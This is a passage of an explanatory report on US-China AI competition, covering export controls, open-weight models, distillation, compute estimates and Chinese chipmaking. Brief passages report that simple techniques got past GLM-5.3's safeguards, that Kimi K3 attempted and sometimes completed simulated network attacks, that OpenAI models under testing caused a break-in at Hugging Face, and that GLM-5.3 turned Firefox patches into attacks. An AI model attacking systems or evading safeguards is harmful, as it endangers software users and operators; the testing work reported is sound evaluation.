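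Patent counts are a doubtful measure of innovation in China because the government rewards innovation with subsidies and tax breaks. A company that has lost revenue and needs support has a reason to file more patents even without better ideas. The 41.3% rise after the 2007 rule also includes utility models, a type of patent that usually protects smaller improvements and that the United States does not offer. The World Bank study counts only invention patents.

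Adjusting for citations helps, but American inventors might stop building on a sanctioned firm's work for legal or political reasons, which would make its patents look worse than they are. R&D spending avoids both problems, but it measures effort rather than results, and firms can relabel other spending as R&D to get tax relief. Hayakawa and Yang found that the most strictly sanctioned firms received extra subsidies but showed no significant rise in R&D, so the money may have covered losses instead of paying for new research.

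### What American suppliers lost

Export controls also cost the companies that would have made the sales. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined 156 American suppliers with Chinese customers that the US government put on the Entity List or two related lists. The suppliers' share prices fell 2.5% more than general market movements would explain, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and about $130 billion in total.

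The suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as the government intended, but they also did less business with other Chinese customers. They became 50–75% more likely to end relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and formed 60–68% fewer new ones. Over the next three years, they did not find replacement customers at home or in allied countries. Their revenue, profitability and employment fell compared with similar firms. The listed Chinese firms found new suppliers in China and bought more from existing suppliers in other countries.

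The $130 billion is an estimate of the companies' lost market value, so it reflects investors' expectations of future profits and gives little direct evidence about research. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending, which suggests the suppliers were protecting their long-term investments. However, Liu, Ruan and Zheng report that American suppliers' patents became less valuable and received fewer citations.

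The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found no evidence that U.S. export controls harmed research in the chip industry. Its study, *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, covers 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries, and uses their statements to investors to identify which ones the controls affected. In the two years after the United States added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, R&D spending rose by about 30% at both affected and unaffected companies, compared with the two years before. Patent filings rose by 21% at affected companies and 12% at the others. After the broader chip controls of October 2022, affected companies increased R&D spending by 68% and unaffected ones by 27%.

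The 2022 comparison cannot show that the controls were harmless. They applied to AI chips and the tools for making them, just before demand for both surged. Companies that sold these products would have grown faster than other chip companies with or without the controls. CSIS itself lists the AI boom and government subsidies as possible explanations. It also chose the companies from a stock index as it stood in September 2024, which excludes any that had done badly enough to drop out by then. The 2019 comparison is less affected by the AI boom and is better evidence that losing Huawei's business did not noticeably reduce research.

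A complete break with China would be a much bigger shock, and the only estimate of its effects cited here is a projection. *Decoupling Risks*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, assumes that American firms would lose all their chip sales to China, which were roughly $77 billion in 2024, and would still spend 17.7% of their remaining revenue on R&D. Their R&D spending would then fall by about $14 billion, or nearly a quarter, in the first year. In a milder scenario based on the Entity List, they would lose a tenth of their Chinese sales and cut R&D by about $1.4 billion.

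The projection depends on the assumption that research falls in proportion to sales. The CSIS figures suggest that it need not, at least when the affected companies are growing quickly elsewhere. ITIF also assumes that American firms would lose the Chinese sales without replacing them, but a company short of manufacturing capacity could sell the same chips to other customers. The estimate is more plausible for ordinary chips, which are easier for Chinese customers to buy from other suppliers and harder for American firms to sell to other customers.

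### When China restricted rare earths

China has also restricted exports. In July 2010, it cut its rare earth export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. These metals go into magnets, batteries and catalysts, usually in tiny amounts, and China mined almost all of the world's supply. In September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with its coastguard boats in disputed waters, and China halted shipments in retaliation. Prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level, depending on the element. China removed the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

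In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each industry relied on five rare earths and how hard those elements were to replace, then compared more exposed industries with less exposed ones before and after 2010. Outside China, the more exposed industries produced a surge of patents for using rare earths more efficiently or doing without them, and these grew faster than patenting in general. Carmakers such as Toyota, Honda and Tesla also announced plans to use less of the metals.

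The explanation depends on how easily users can switch to something else. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and labour. If the price of rare earths is multiplied by p and technology stays the same, spending on rare earths relative to labour is multiplied by

p^(1 − σ)

With a tenfold price rise and an elasticity of 0.5, relative spending on the metal more than triples, so an invention that halves the amount of metal in each product becomes much more valuable. With an elasticity of 2, relative spending falls to a tenth because users switch to something else, so the invention would save little. Alfaro and colleagues estimate that the elasticity is well below 1 in many industries.

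The restrictions may have helped some of the industries they threatened. Outside China, annual export growth in an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation above average rose by 0.35 percentage points relative to less exposed industries between 2002–2009 and 2010–2018. That adds up to almost 3% over eight years. Growing demand for batteries, which are among the heaviest users of rare earths, could have produced a similar pattern. But rare-earth-intensive industries inside China, which had plenty of the metals, did not have the same growth, which suggests that rising demand was not the whole explanation.

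In a trade model that Alfaro and colleagues fitted to these results, new technology removes almost all of the economic loss that the restrictions would otherwise have caused outside China. But other countries remained dependent on China. New mines were slow to open, and the main American one reopened but shut again when its owner went bankrupt. China still does about 90% of the world's rare-earth processing, and it was able to use export controls as leverage again in 2025. This kind of invention, which Clayton and colleagues' model leaves out, can make a restriction much less harmful to its targets without removing the chokepoint.

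### Do these results apply to AI chips?

The goods in the 2007 rule were mostly electrical and mechanical equipment. An advanced AI chip is much harder to replace because its production depends on several chokepoints, including lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms that cannot buy such chips have the same reason to do more research as importers had in 2007, but their research may achieve much less, because many small patented improvements are not enough to build a working chip plant. The World Bank found that firms lost less in sectors where China was close to the American level, which also suggests that the damage would be greater in advanced chipmaking, where China is further behind.

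Early trade data show Chinese buyers turning to other suppliers. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, examines four rounds of American export controls between 2020 and 2023. The controls cut American chip exports to China by 21%. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China from a group of other economies rose by 66%, about $11.5 billion a year above the earlier average, and the European Union and Japan gained most. The increase began about eight months after new controls and persisted.

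Chinese chipmakers could thus expand with foreign tools, at least for a while, instead of inventing their own. Bonnet and colleagues think that China was partly preparing for stricter controls. If so, some of these purchases are stockpiling and will not continue. Japan and the Netherlands also introduced their own restrictions on equipment in 2023. The study measures trade up to August 2024, not innovation, so it does not show what Chinese toolmakers will achieve once foreign machines are no longer available. Rhodium Group found that their sales have grown quickly since then, but sales of tools for ordinary chips do not prove that they can make tools for the most advanced ones.

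In the rare-earth case, manufacturers learned to use less of the metals before mining companies could open new mines. AI developers may respond the same way, learning to use less compute before Chinese plants can match TSMC. Moonshot's gain in training efficiency would fit this pattern.

Unlike a technique for saving rare earths, which was worth little to manufacturers in China because they had plenty of them, a technique for saving compute is useful to every AI developer. An American company that copies it can train a better model on its larger stock of chips. Techniques that Chinese developers invent under export controls could therefore speed up AI everywhere, especially when developers publish their methods or release open-weight models, without doing much to close the gap between China and the United States.

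Researchers can now start to test this with patent applications. Patent offices publish them about 18 months after filing, so by December 2026 most applications from the first two and a half years after the October 2022 controls were public. Finding a comparison group will be the hard part, because nearly every Chinese company that develops advanced AI wants the chips that the United States has restricted.

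## Open-weight models: adaptation, copying and separate systems

American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight models, but Chinese companies now lead in releasing them. One explanation is that American chip restrictions made openness and efficiency more attractive in China. A developer with too few chips to serve many customers can let them run its model on their own machines. Programmers who fear losing access to American models also have a reason to prefer open-weight models, which they can keep.

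In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this response in policy documents, model releases, scientific papers, patents and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Programmers can make a personal copy of a GitHub project, called a fork, to use or change it. The researchers counted weekly forks in the five weeks around each of four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022, their expansion in October 2023 and another revision in December 2024.

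Around these events, weekly forks (copies) of projects related to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, rose by 143 per thousand projects in the China-associated group and by 12 per thousand in the US-associated group. The difference was largest around the events that directly restricted chips. Jin and colleagues also compared these projects with unrelated software projects, to allow for a general rise in Chinese activity.

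The labels "China-associated" and "US-associated" are rough because they depend only on the time of day. Forks made in the first 18 hours of the day count as China-associated, and the rest count as US-associated. If the study uses universal time, as GitHub's public records do, someone who copies a project at ten in the morning in London or New York is counted as China-associated. If forks were spread evenly over the day, a worldwide surge would raise the China-associated figure three times as much as the US-associated one. The actual ratio is about twelve, so the uneven split probably does not explain the whole difference, but people in Europe and India are also at work during those 18 hours.

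The study is evidence of an association between American policy and Chinese interest in open models, but it cannot show that one caused the other. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the same month as the last policy event. Programmers may have copied related projects because V3 was good, regardless of the policy. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidises American chipmaking, so it is a poor test of how people respond to a restriction. It also came only about eight weeks before the October 2022 controls, so some of the same weeks could count as both after one event and before the next.

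Chinese policy also favoured openness well before the chip controls. The government's "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015 encouraged open and collaborative innovation, and its 14th Five-Year Plan, adopted in 2021, made open source part of national digital policy. The controls may have strengthened this existing preference. Z.ai and Moonshot, two Chinese start-ups, moved from a mix of open and closed models to more open releases, but new companies also have a commercial reason to give away models that few people have heard of.

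### More research on saving compute

Jin and colleagues also found that, after the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted towards efficiency research more than American researchers did. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers up to the end of 2025 for six topics, including ways to compress models, train them with less compute and run them on phones.

Their measure subtracts the number of American author contributions from the number of Chinese ones, without adjusting for how much each country publishes. Suppose each country starts with 1,000 contributions, a tenth of them on efficiency. If China's total doubles and the American total stays the same, the gap on efficiency widens by 100, even though both countries still devote a tenth of their work to efficiency. Chinese AI research grew quickly over these years. The papers also begin in 2022, so there are only three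 quarters before the controls in which to see any earlier trend.

### How DeepSeek and Moonshot used their chips

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are the best-known efficient Chinese models. DeepSeek trained them on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the American export rules of the time. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word), because its "mixture of experts" design sends each token to only a few specialised parts of the model. DeepSeek also saved memory by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up half as much space as the usual 16-bit ones, and by storing a compressed record of the earlier text.

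The H800 transfers data to other chips more slowly than the version Nvidia sold elsewhere. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that kept the chips calculating while data was being transferred. This software is more direct evidence of adaptation than DeepSeek's use of a mixture of experts, because it dealt with the slower transfer that the American rules had caused. The French company Mistral used a mixture of experts in 2023 without facing any such restriction.

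DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. DeepSeek had the model attempt each problem several times and scored the attempts against each other, so it did not need to train a second large model to judge them. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* describes R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

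DeepSeek's later models are still cheap. By the end of April 2026, its V4 Pro scored 52 on a general index of ability, compared with 54 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and 60 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). On short cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On a longer test, V4 Pro did worse than the best closed models from seven months earlier, so a customer could not always replace a closed model with V4 Pro. Prices reflect profit margins as well as compute.

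Moonshot has relied more on scale. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3. *Kimi K3*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, attributes the model's performance to scaling up known methods, including better data, algorithms and training tools. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs the same to use as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, according to the software developer Willison. DeepSeek offers a much larger discount. Chip shortages may have made Chinese companies more careful with compute, but at least one is still building very large models.

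### Distillation

Chinese developers may also have caught up by distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. They can pay once for an American model's answer to a difficult question, then reuse that answer to train their own models. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviews more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and traces the spread of distillation from academic experiments into industry.

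Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to improve a model from Alibaba. That is very little text by the standards of AI training, so a developer does not need to extract much from a rival to benefit. But Alibaba had already trained its model, at far greater expense. Distillation cannot reproduce everything that a leading model can do, and it does not remove the need for chips.

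In a September 2026 joint advisory on distillation, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They said the companies often went through intermediaries that hid who was making the requests, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They also said that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy, and that DeepSeek used it to train both V3 and R1.

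Chinese officials had already responded to similar complaints in July, at a meeting with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu. An American official told Reuters that they defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. The official also said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

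All three sources were anonymous, and none was clearly neutral. The number of tokens extracted cannot settle the dispute either, because we cannot tell from it how much worse the models would have been without them. A model that learned mostly by copying other models should do badly at tasks those models refuse. American companies restrict help with hacking, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails American models by so much at it. But a shortage of compute for specialised training could cause the same weakness, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did much better at hacking a few weeks later.

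The speed of Moonshot's latest release makes it less likely that copying alone explains the model's performance. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days after the first closed model to reach the same level became available. That left little time to collect answers from the closed model and train on them, though Moonshot could have used older American models.

Distillation and scarcity partly overlap as explanations. A developer with few chips has more reason to reuse answers that took a lot of computing to produce, and Jin and colleagues count papers on distillation as part of the shift towards efficiency. If the American accusation is right, chip restrictions may have encouraged Chinese companies to rely on American models in a new way. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs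 elsewhere. If American companies manage to block most of the extraction, the effect on the gap may show how much distillation matters. The gap should widen noticeably if distillation is the main cause, and much less if it is one of several.

### How far behind are they?

A common way to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones is to find the first closed model that reached an open-weight model's score and count the time since that closed model's release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for 3 December 2026, using an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, compared with 368 for the best closed model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched or exceeded Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

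Other estimates range from about three months to ten.

| Estimate | What the tests cover | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | The best models from January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |

Barry's October 2026 piece for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 sets of tests, gives the longest estimate of the lag. It found that open-weight models were 8–10 months behind on tests with private questions but 4–6 months behind on tests with public ones. Developers can train on public questions, or on similar ones, and raise a model's score without making it equally good at new problems. A government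 that relied on public tests could therefore think its rival was closer than it was.

The measured lag also depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights and 93 days a month later, because a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Even two indices from the same company can give different results. Artificial Analysis' main index put Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at launch, while the company's index designed for comparisons over time, which Raschka used, put them level.

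Two closed models made unusually large advances in cybersecurity in April 2026, and the open-weight models that UK AISI compared had not matched them. But open-weight models do not always lag further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had the general ability of a model from December 2025 but the cybersecurity ability of one from February 2026.

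These estimates count only closed models that the public can use. If an American company held back a strong model for six months to test it, the measured lag would shrink without any progress in China. A short lag is therefore weak evidence that the leader has no time left for safety, since it may already be using some of its lead for testing.

### Are models dividing into two systems?

So far, researchers in China and the United States use each other's models freely. Jin and colleagues searched scientific papers for the names of five families of open models, two Chinese and three Western. Researchers in both countries mentioned the Chinese models at similar rates, though company researchers modestly preferred models from their own country. On GitHub, programmers in both countries initially adopted new models at about the same speed, but adoption kept growing for longer in China.

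American patents, by contrast, often name Llama, ChatGPT or Claude, but almost never the Chinese models Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues think lawyers and concerns about regulation discourage companies from naming Chinese technology. If so, patents understate how much American companies use it. Some of the gap may also come from the delay before patent applications become public. Meta released Llama almost two years before DeepSeek released R1, so patents that mention Llama have had much longer to be published.

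Businesses seem to be adopting open-weight models mainly because they are cheap. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes the head of Kong, an American software company, who said use had surged over the previous quarter because the leading models were too expensive. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price. Both executives have an interest in this trend, since Kong sells software and Mozilla promotes open source, but Coinbase's use of Chinese models supports their account. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open-weight models.

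Most official bans have been narrower. In early 2025, Italy blocked DeepSeek's app over data protection, and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices. Blocking an app stops data from going to the company's servers, but people can still run the downloaded model on their own servers. In 2026, the US government debated a broader ban on open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Meanwhile, American developers have released more open-weight models, including Amazon's Ergo on 1 December.

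Openness does not guarantee that the United States and China will keep sharing a system. After American restrictions limited Huawei's use of Android, it supported OpenHarmony, an operating system whose code anyone can use but which gave developers a separate platform to build on. The same could happen with AI if Chinese developers design their models mainly for Huawei's chips and the software that runs on them. For now, people can run the leading Chinese models with ordinary tools on American hardware, so the market for models is much less divided than the market for chips.

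For other countries, these models are insurance against losing access to American ones. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recommend that small and middle powers use them this way, alongside negotiated guarantees of access and shared regional capacity. They find this insurance "more capable and more politically exposed" than commonly assumed. A government that installed Kimi K3 could keep using it if relations with China worsened, but Moonshot might keep its next model closed, or Washington might pressure countries that used Kimi K3.

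### Models that nobody can recall

Open weights help people inspect a model as well as keep access to it. Outside researchers can study its internal workings, run it without sending anyone their data and be sure that nobody has changed it since they last tested it. UK AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research. However, weights only partly show how a developer made a model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data. Without one, inspectors would have trouble finding out whether a model was trained on a rival's outputs.

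The disadvantage of open weights is that a developer cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and improve its safeguards. Once others have the weights, they can remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. The US government could make Anthropic shut off two models in June 2026, but no government could shut off a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

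Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, British and American testers reported that it was well below the best American models at hacking but better than earlier open-weight ones (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and it could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly protected network that nobody was defending. The testers called their results preliminary because they had run only a few tests. They had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full capabilities.

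TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence. The episode shows that two allied governments can test a Chinese model together within a week, but the test gave them no power over its release.

Companies sometimes delay publishing a model despite competition. Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that in August Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work. The delay seems to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their tests but did not work on Anthropic's own protected models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers found something similar for Kimi K3.

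Closed models can also cause harm. The July break-in at Hugging Face came from OpenAI's models, which the company was testing with reduced safeguards in an environment it wrongly believed was isolated. Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model, which was more useful than commercial models because no company could block the defenders' requests. Attackers benefit from the same freedom, and neither this incident nor the test results can show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

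UK AISI treats the months before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the two models behind the April advance, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But finding a flaw protects users only once they install the repair. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Software companies would need to deliver repairs faster to make full use of the head start.

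## Who has the computing power

Anyone can copy an open-weight model, but training its successor or running it for millions of people takes a large number of chips. No government or company publishes a full account of who has them, so figures for each country's compute are estimates.

### From chips to capacity

To estimate computing power, researchers usually start with chip sales. They work out how many chips of each type a company has sold, multiply each number by that chip's performance, and add up the results. They often give the total in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would have the same computing power.

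American export rules use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, has a TPP of about 2,400, so it would take almost seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100.

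Researchers can also survey data centres and scale up. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports on an Epoch AI survey of more than 60 very large sites, some of them still under construction. Together they have the computing power of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. The world total is then

12 million ÷ 0.27 ≈ 44 million H100 equivalents

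In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated each country's share of AI compute from customs records, which was possible because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and China about 10%. If the world total is 44 million H100 equivalents, that would be roughly 32 million for the United States and 4.4 million for China. China had 18% of the chips, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

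These conversions could be wrong in several ways. The world total is right only if the 12 million and the 27% refer to the same sites on the same date. The date matters because Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, a three-month-old figure is about a quarter too low.

Customs records have other gaps. Taiwan's would not show chips that China makes for itself, and a chip smuggled out of Malaysia may still count as Malaysian. Epoch AI's separate count of chips by owner, which leaves out smuggled chips, gave Chinese companies about half the share that the October estimate gives China. Even a perfect count of chips by country would miss Chinese companies that rent data centres abroad.

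The answer also depends on how performance is measured. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares two measures of the same stock of chips. Ordinary compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold. How fast a chip runs a model depends heavily on how fast it can read its memory, which total processing performance (TPP) ignores. A country with many older chips could be further behind in running agents than its share of compute suggests.

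The American share is rising and was 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026. Liang counts only three Chinese sites among the world's 60 largest. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, slower than in 2023. China therefore has to add compute very quickly just to keep its share.

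### How Chinese companies use American chips

Chinese companies have bought American chips under licence, obtained smuggled ones and rented others in data centres abroad.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security made it easier to get a license to sell certain chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, a seller may send China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers so that it does not rent the chips to anyone the rules exclude.

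Washington approved Nvidia's H200 and a chip from its American competitor AMD for sale to China. Beijing then urged companies not to buy American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planned to cap imports, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Tao (2026), *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reports that H200 shipments had stopped by the end of November.

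Smuggling is much harder to measure. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If they were all H100s that each needed 1.4 kilowatts, including a share of the server and cooling, there would be about 1.1 million of them, or a quarter of the 4.4 million H100 equivalents estimated above.

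The public evidence from Nanos and colleagues comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending. Differences in recording methods explain some of the gap. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which Nanos and colleagues think only AI hardware could explain.

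They put this suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If an eight-chip server cost $400,000 and drew 12 kilowatts, that money would buy 27,500 servers needing 330 megawatts in total, less than a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The larger estimate must therefore depend mostly on earlier shipments, other routes and SemiAnalysis's private data. The public figures are good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but not of the full amount.

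Chinese developers could legally rent chips abroad. They could train a model in a Malaysian data centre, for example, and bring home only the finished weights, so no chips entered China. Chinese companies got as much as a quarter of their computing power this way, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the release of Kimi K3 drew American officials' attention to the practice, and that by August 2026 they were mapping who rented what.

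Whether an arrangement counts as renting or smuggling depends on who controls the chips and what the seller was told. Singapore-based Megaspeed was under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. On 23 November, the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List.

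### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed its remote-access rule on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, which is unusual.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips knowing that they will go to a data centre that supplies a significant amount of compute to companies from certain places. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. Because it depends on the customer rather than the data centre's location, a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by renting compute through a subsidiary in Singapore. Officials will decide on licences case by case.

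"Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. About 760 H100s would reach it. A start-up could adapt an existing model with fewer chips than that, but nobody could train a frontier model with so few in a reasonable time. An operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites if those sites are linked and share the load.

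Data centres that were already above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Operators that plan to keep growing have more to lose from this threat than those that already have all the chips they want, although chips age and customers will expect newer ones. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements as contestable, so operators may challenge parts of the rule.

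The rule also targets smuggling routes. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the shipments, unless they want to serve Chinese developers. Although the rule is aimed at China, it has made it harder for non-American companies to build data centres in these five countries. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

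Factories that make or package advanced processors must now presume that the processors are restricted AI chips. The rule gives them fewer ways to rebut this presumption when the designer is in a restricted country or has a parent company there. This should make it harder for Chinese designers to have AI chips made abroad.

The first effects came quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. The Wall Street Journal suggested that American companies, which struggle to build enough data centres at home, might take over the freed capacity. China's commerce ministry objected on 17 November that the rule interfered with normal trade.

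Chinese companies still have several ways to get computing power. According to Nanos and colleagues, they can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China, because the chips never leave the country and so are not exported. Compute for systems that recommend products or videos is exempt, which could tempt companies to describe other work that way. The US government can also grant licences at its discretion, so it could use the rule as a ban or to steer Chinese customers towards suppliers it trusts. The rule also does nothing about smuggled chips already running in China.

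### What China can make

According to CSIS, the research firm TrendForce projects that domestic suppliers will have 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. That share can rise even if Chinese factories make no more chips. For example, if Chinese buyers take 500,000 domestic chips and 500,000 foreign ones, the domestic share is 50%. If controls then halve the foreign supply, the domestic share rises to 67%.

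Chip output is a better measure when adjusted for performance. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which it describes as comparable to the H20. By total processing performance, 100,000 H20s equal about 15,000 H100s, or around 0.3% of China's estimated total. For running models, they equal more H100s than that because the H20 has fast memory. CSIS lists Huawei, Baidu and Cambricon among at least nine Chinese companies that have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips. That threshold is too low to show whether any of them can supply a national industry.

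The analysts Tao interviewed think Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already do much of the work of running existing models. Programmers have adapted vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, to run DeepSeek's V4 Pro on several Huawei systems. China could therefore use its own chips to run models for its population and save its American chips for training, where the domestic ones are further behind. Huawei's systems need more electricity for the same work, but China has electricity to spare.

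Manufacturing is a tighter limit. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, reported capacity of about 1.12 million wafers a month (measured as eight-inch discs of silicon) at the end of September 2026, up 10% in a year. Most such figures are a poor measure of AI chip production because they count wafers for every kind of chip, including the cheap ones in cars and appliances. CSIS finds that controls on chipmaking tools have kept Chinese plants from advancing far beyond the 7-nanometre generation of chips, which is several years behind TSMC's best. Without ASML's most advanced machines, a plant has to print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

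Chinese companies make a growing share of their country's chipmaking tools. CSIS puts that share at 35% in 2025, up from 25% in 2024, while Rhodium Group's earlier figure implies about a quarter. The gains are greatest in tools that etch silicon or deposit thin films on it, where Chinese suppliers have reached 40%. An industry expert in Tao's article names advanced lithography as the remaining bottleneck. A plant needs every type of tool, so strength in etching does not make up for a missing lithography machine.

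A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which American rules control separately, could hold China back even if its processors improve. A Chinese company that made a million good processors but could find memory for only 400,000 of them would have just 400,000 AI chips to sell.

### Selling or denying

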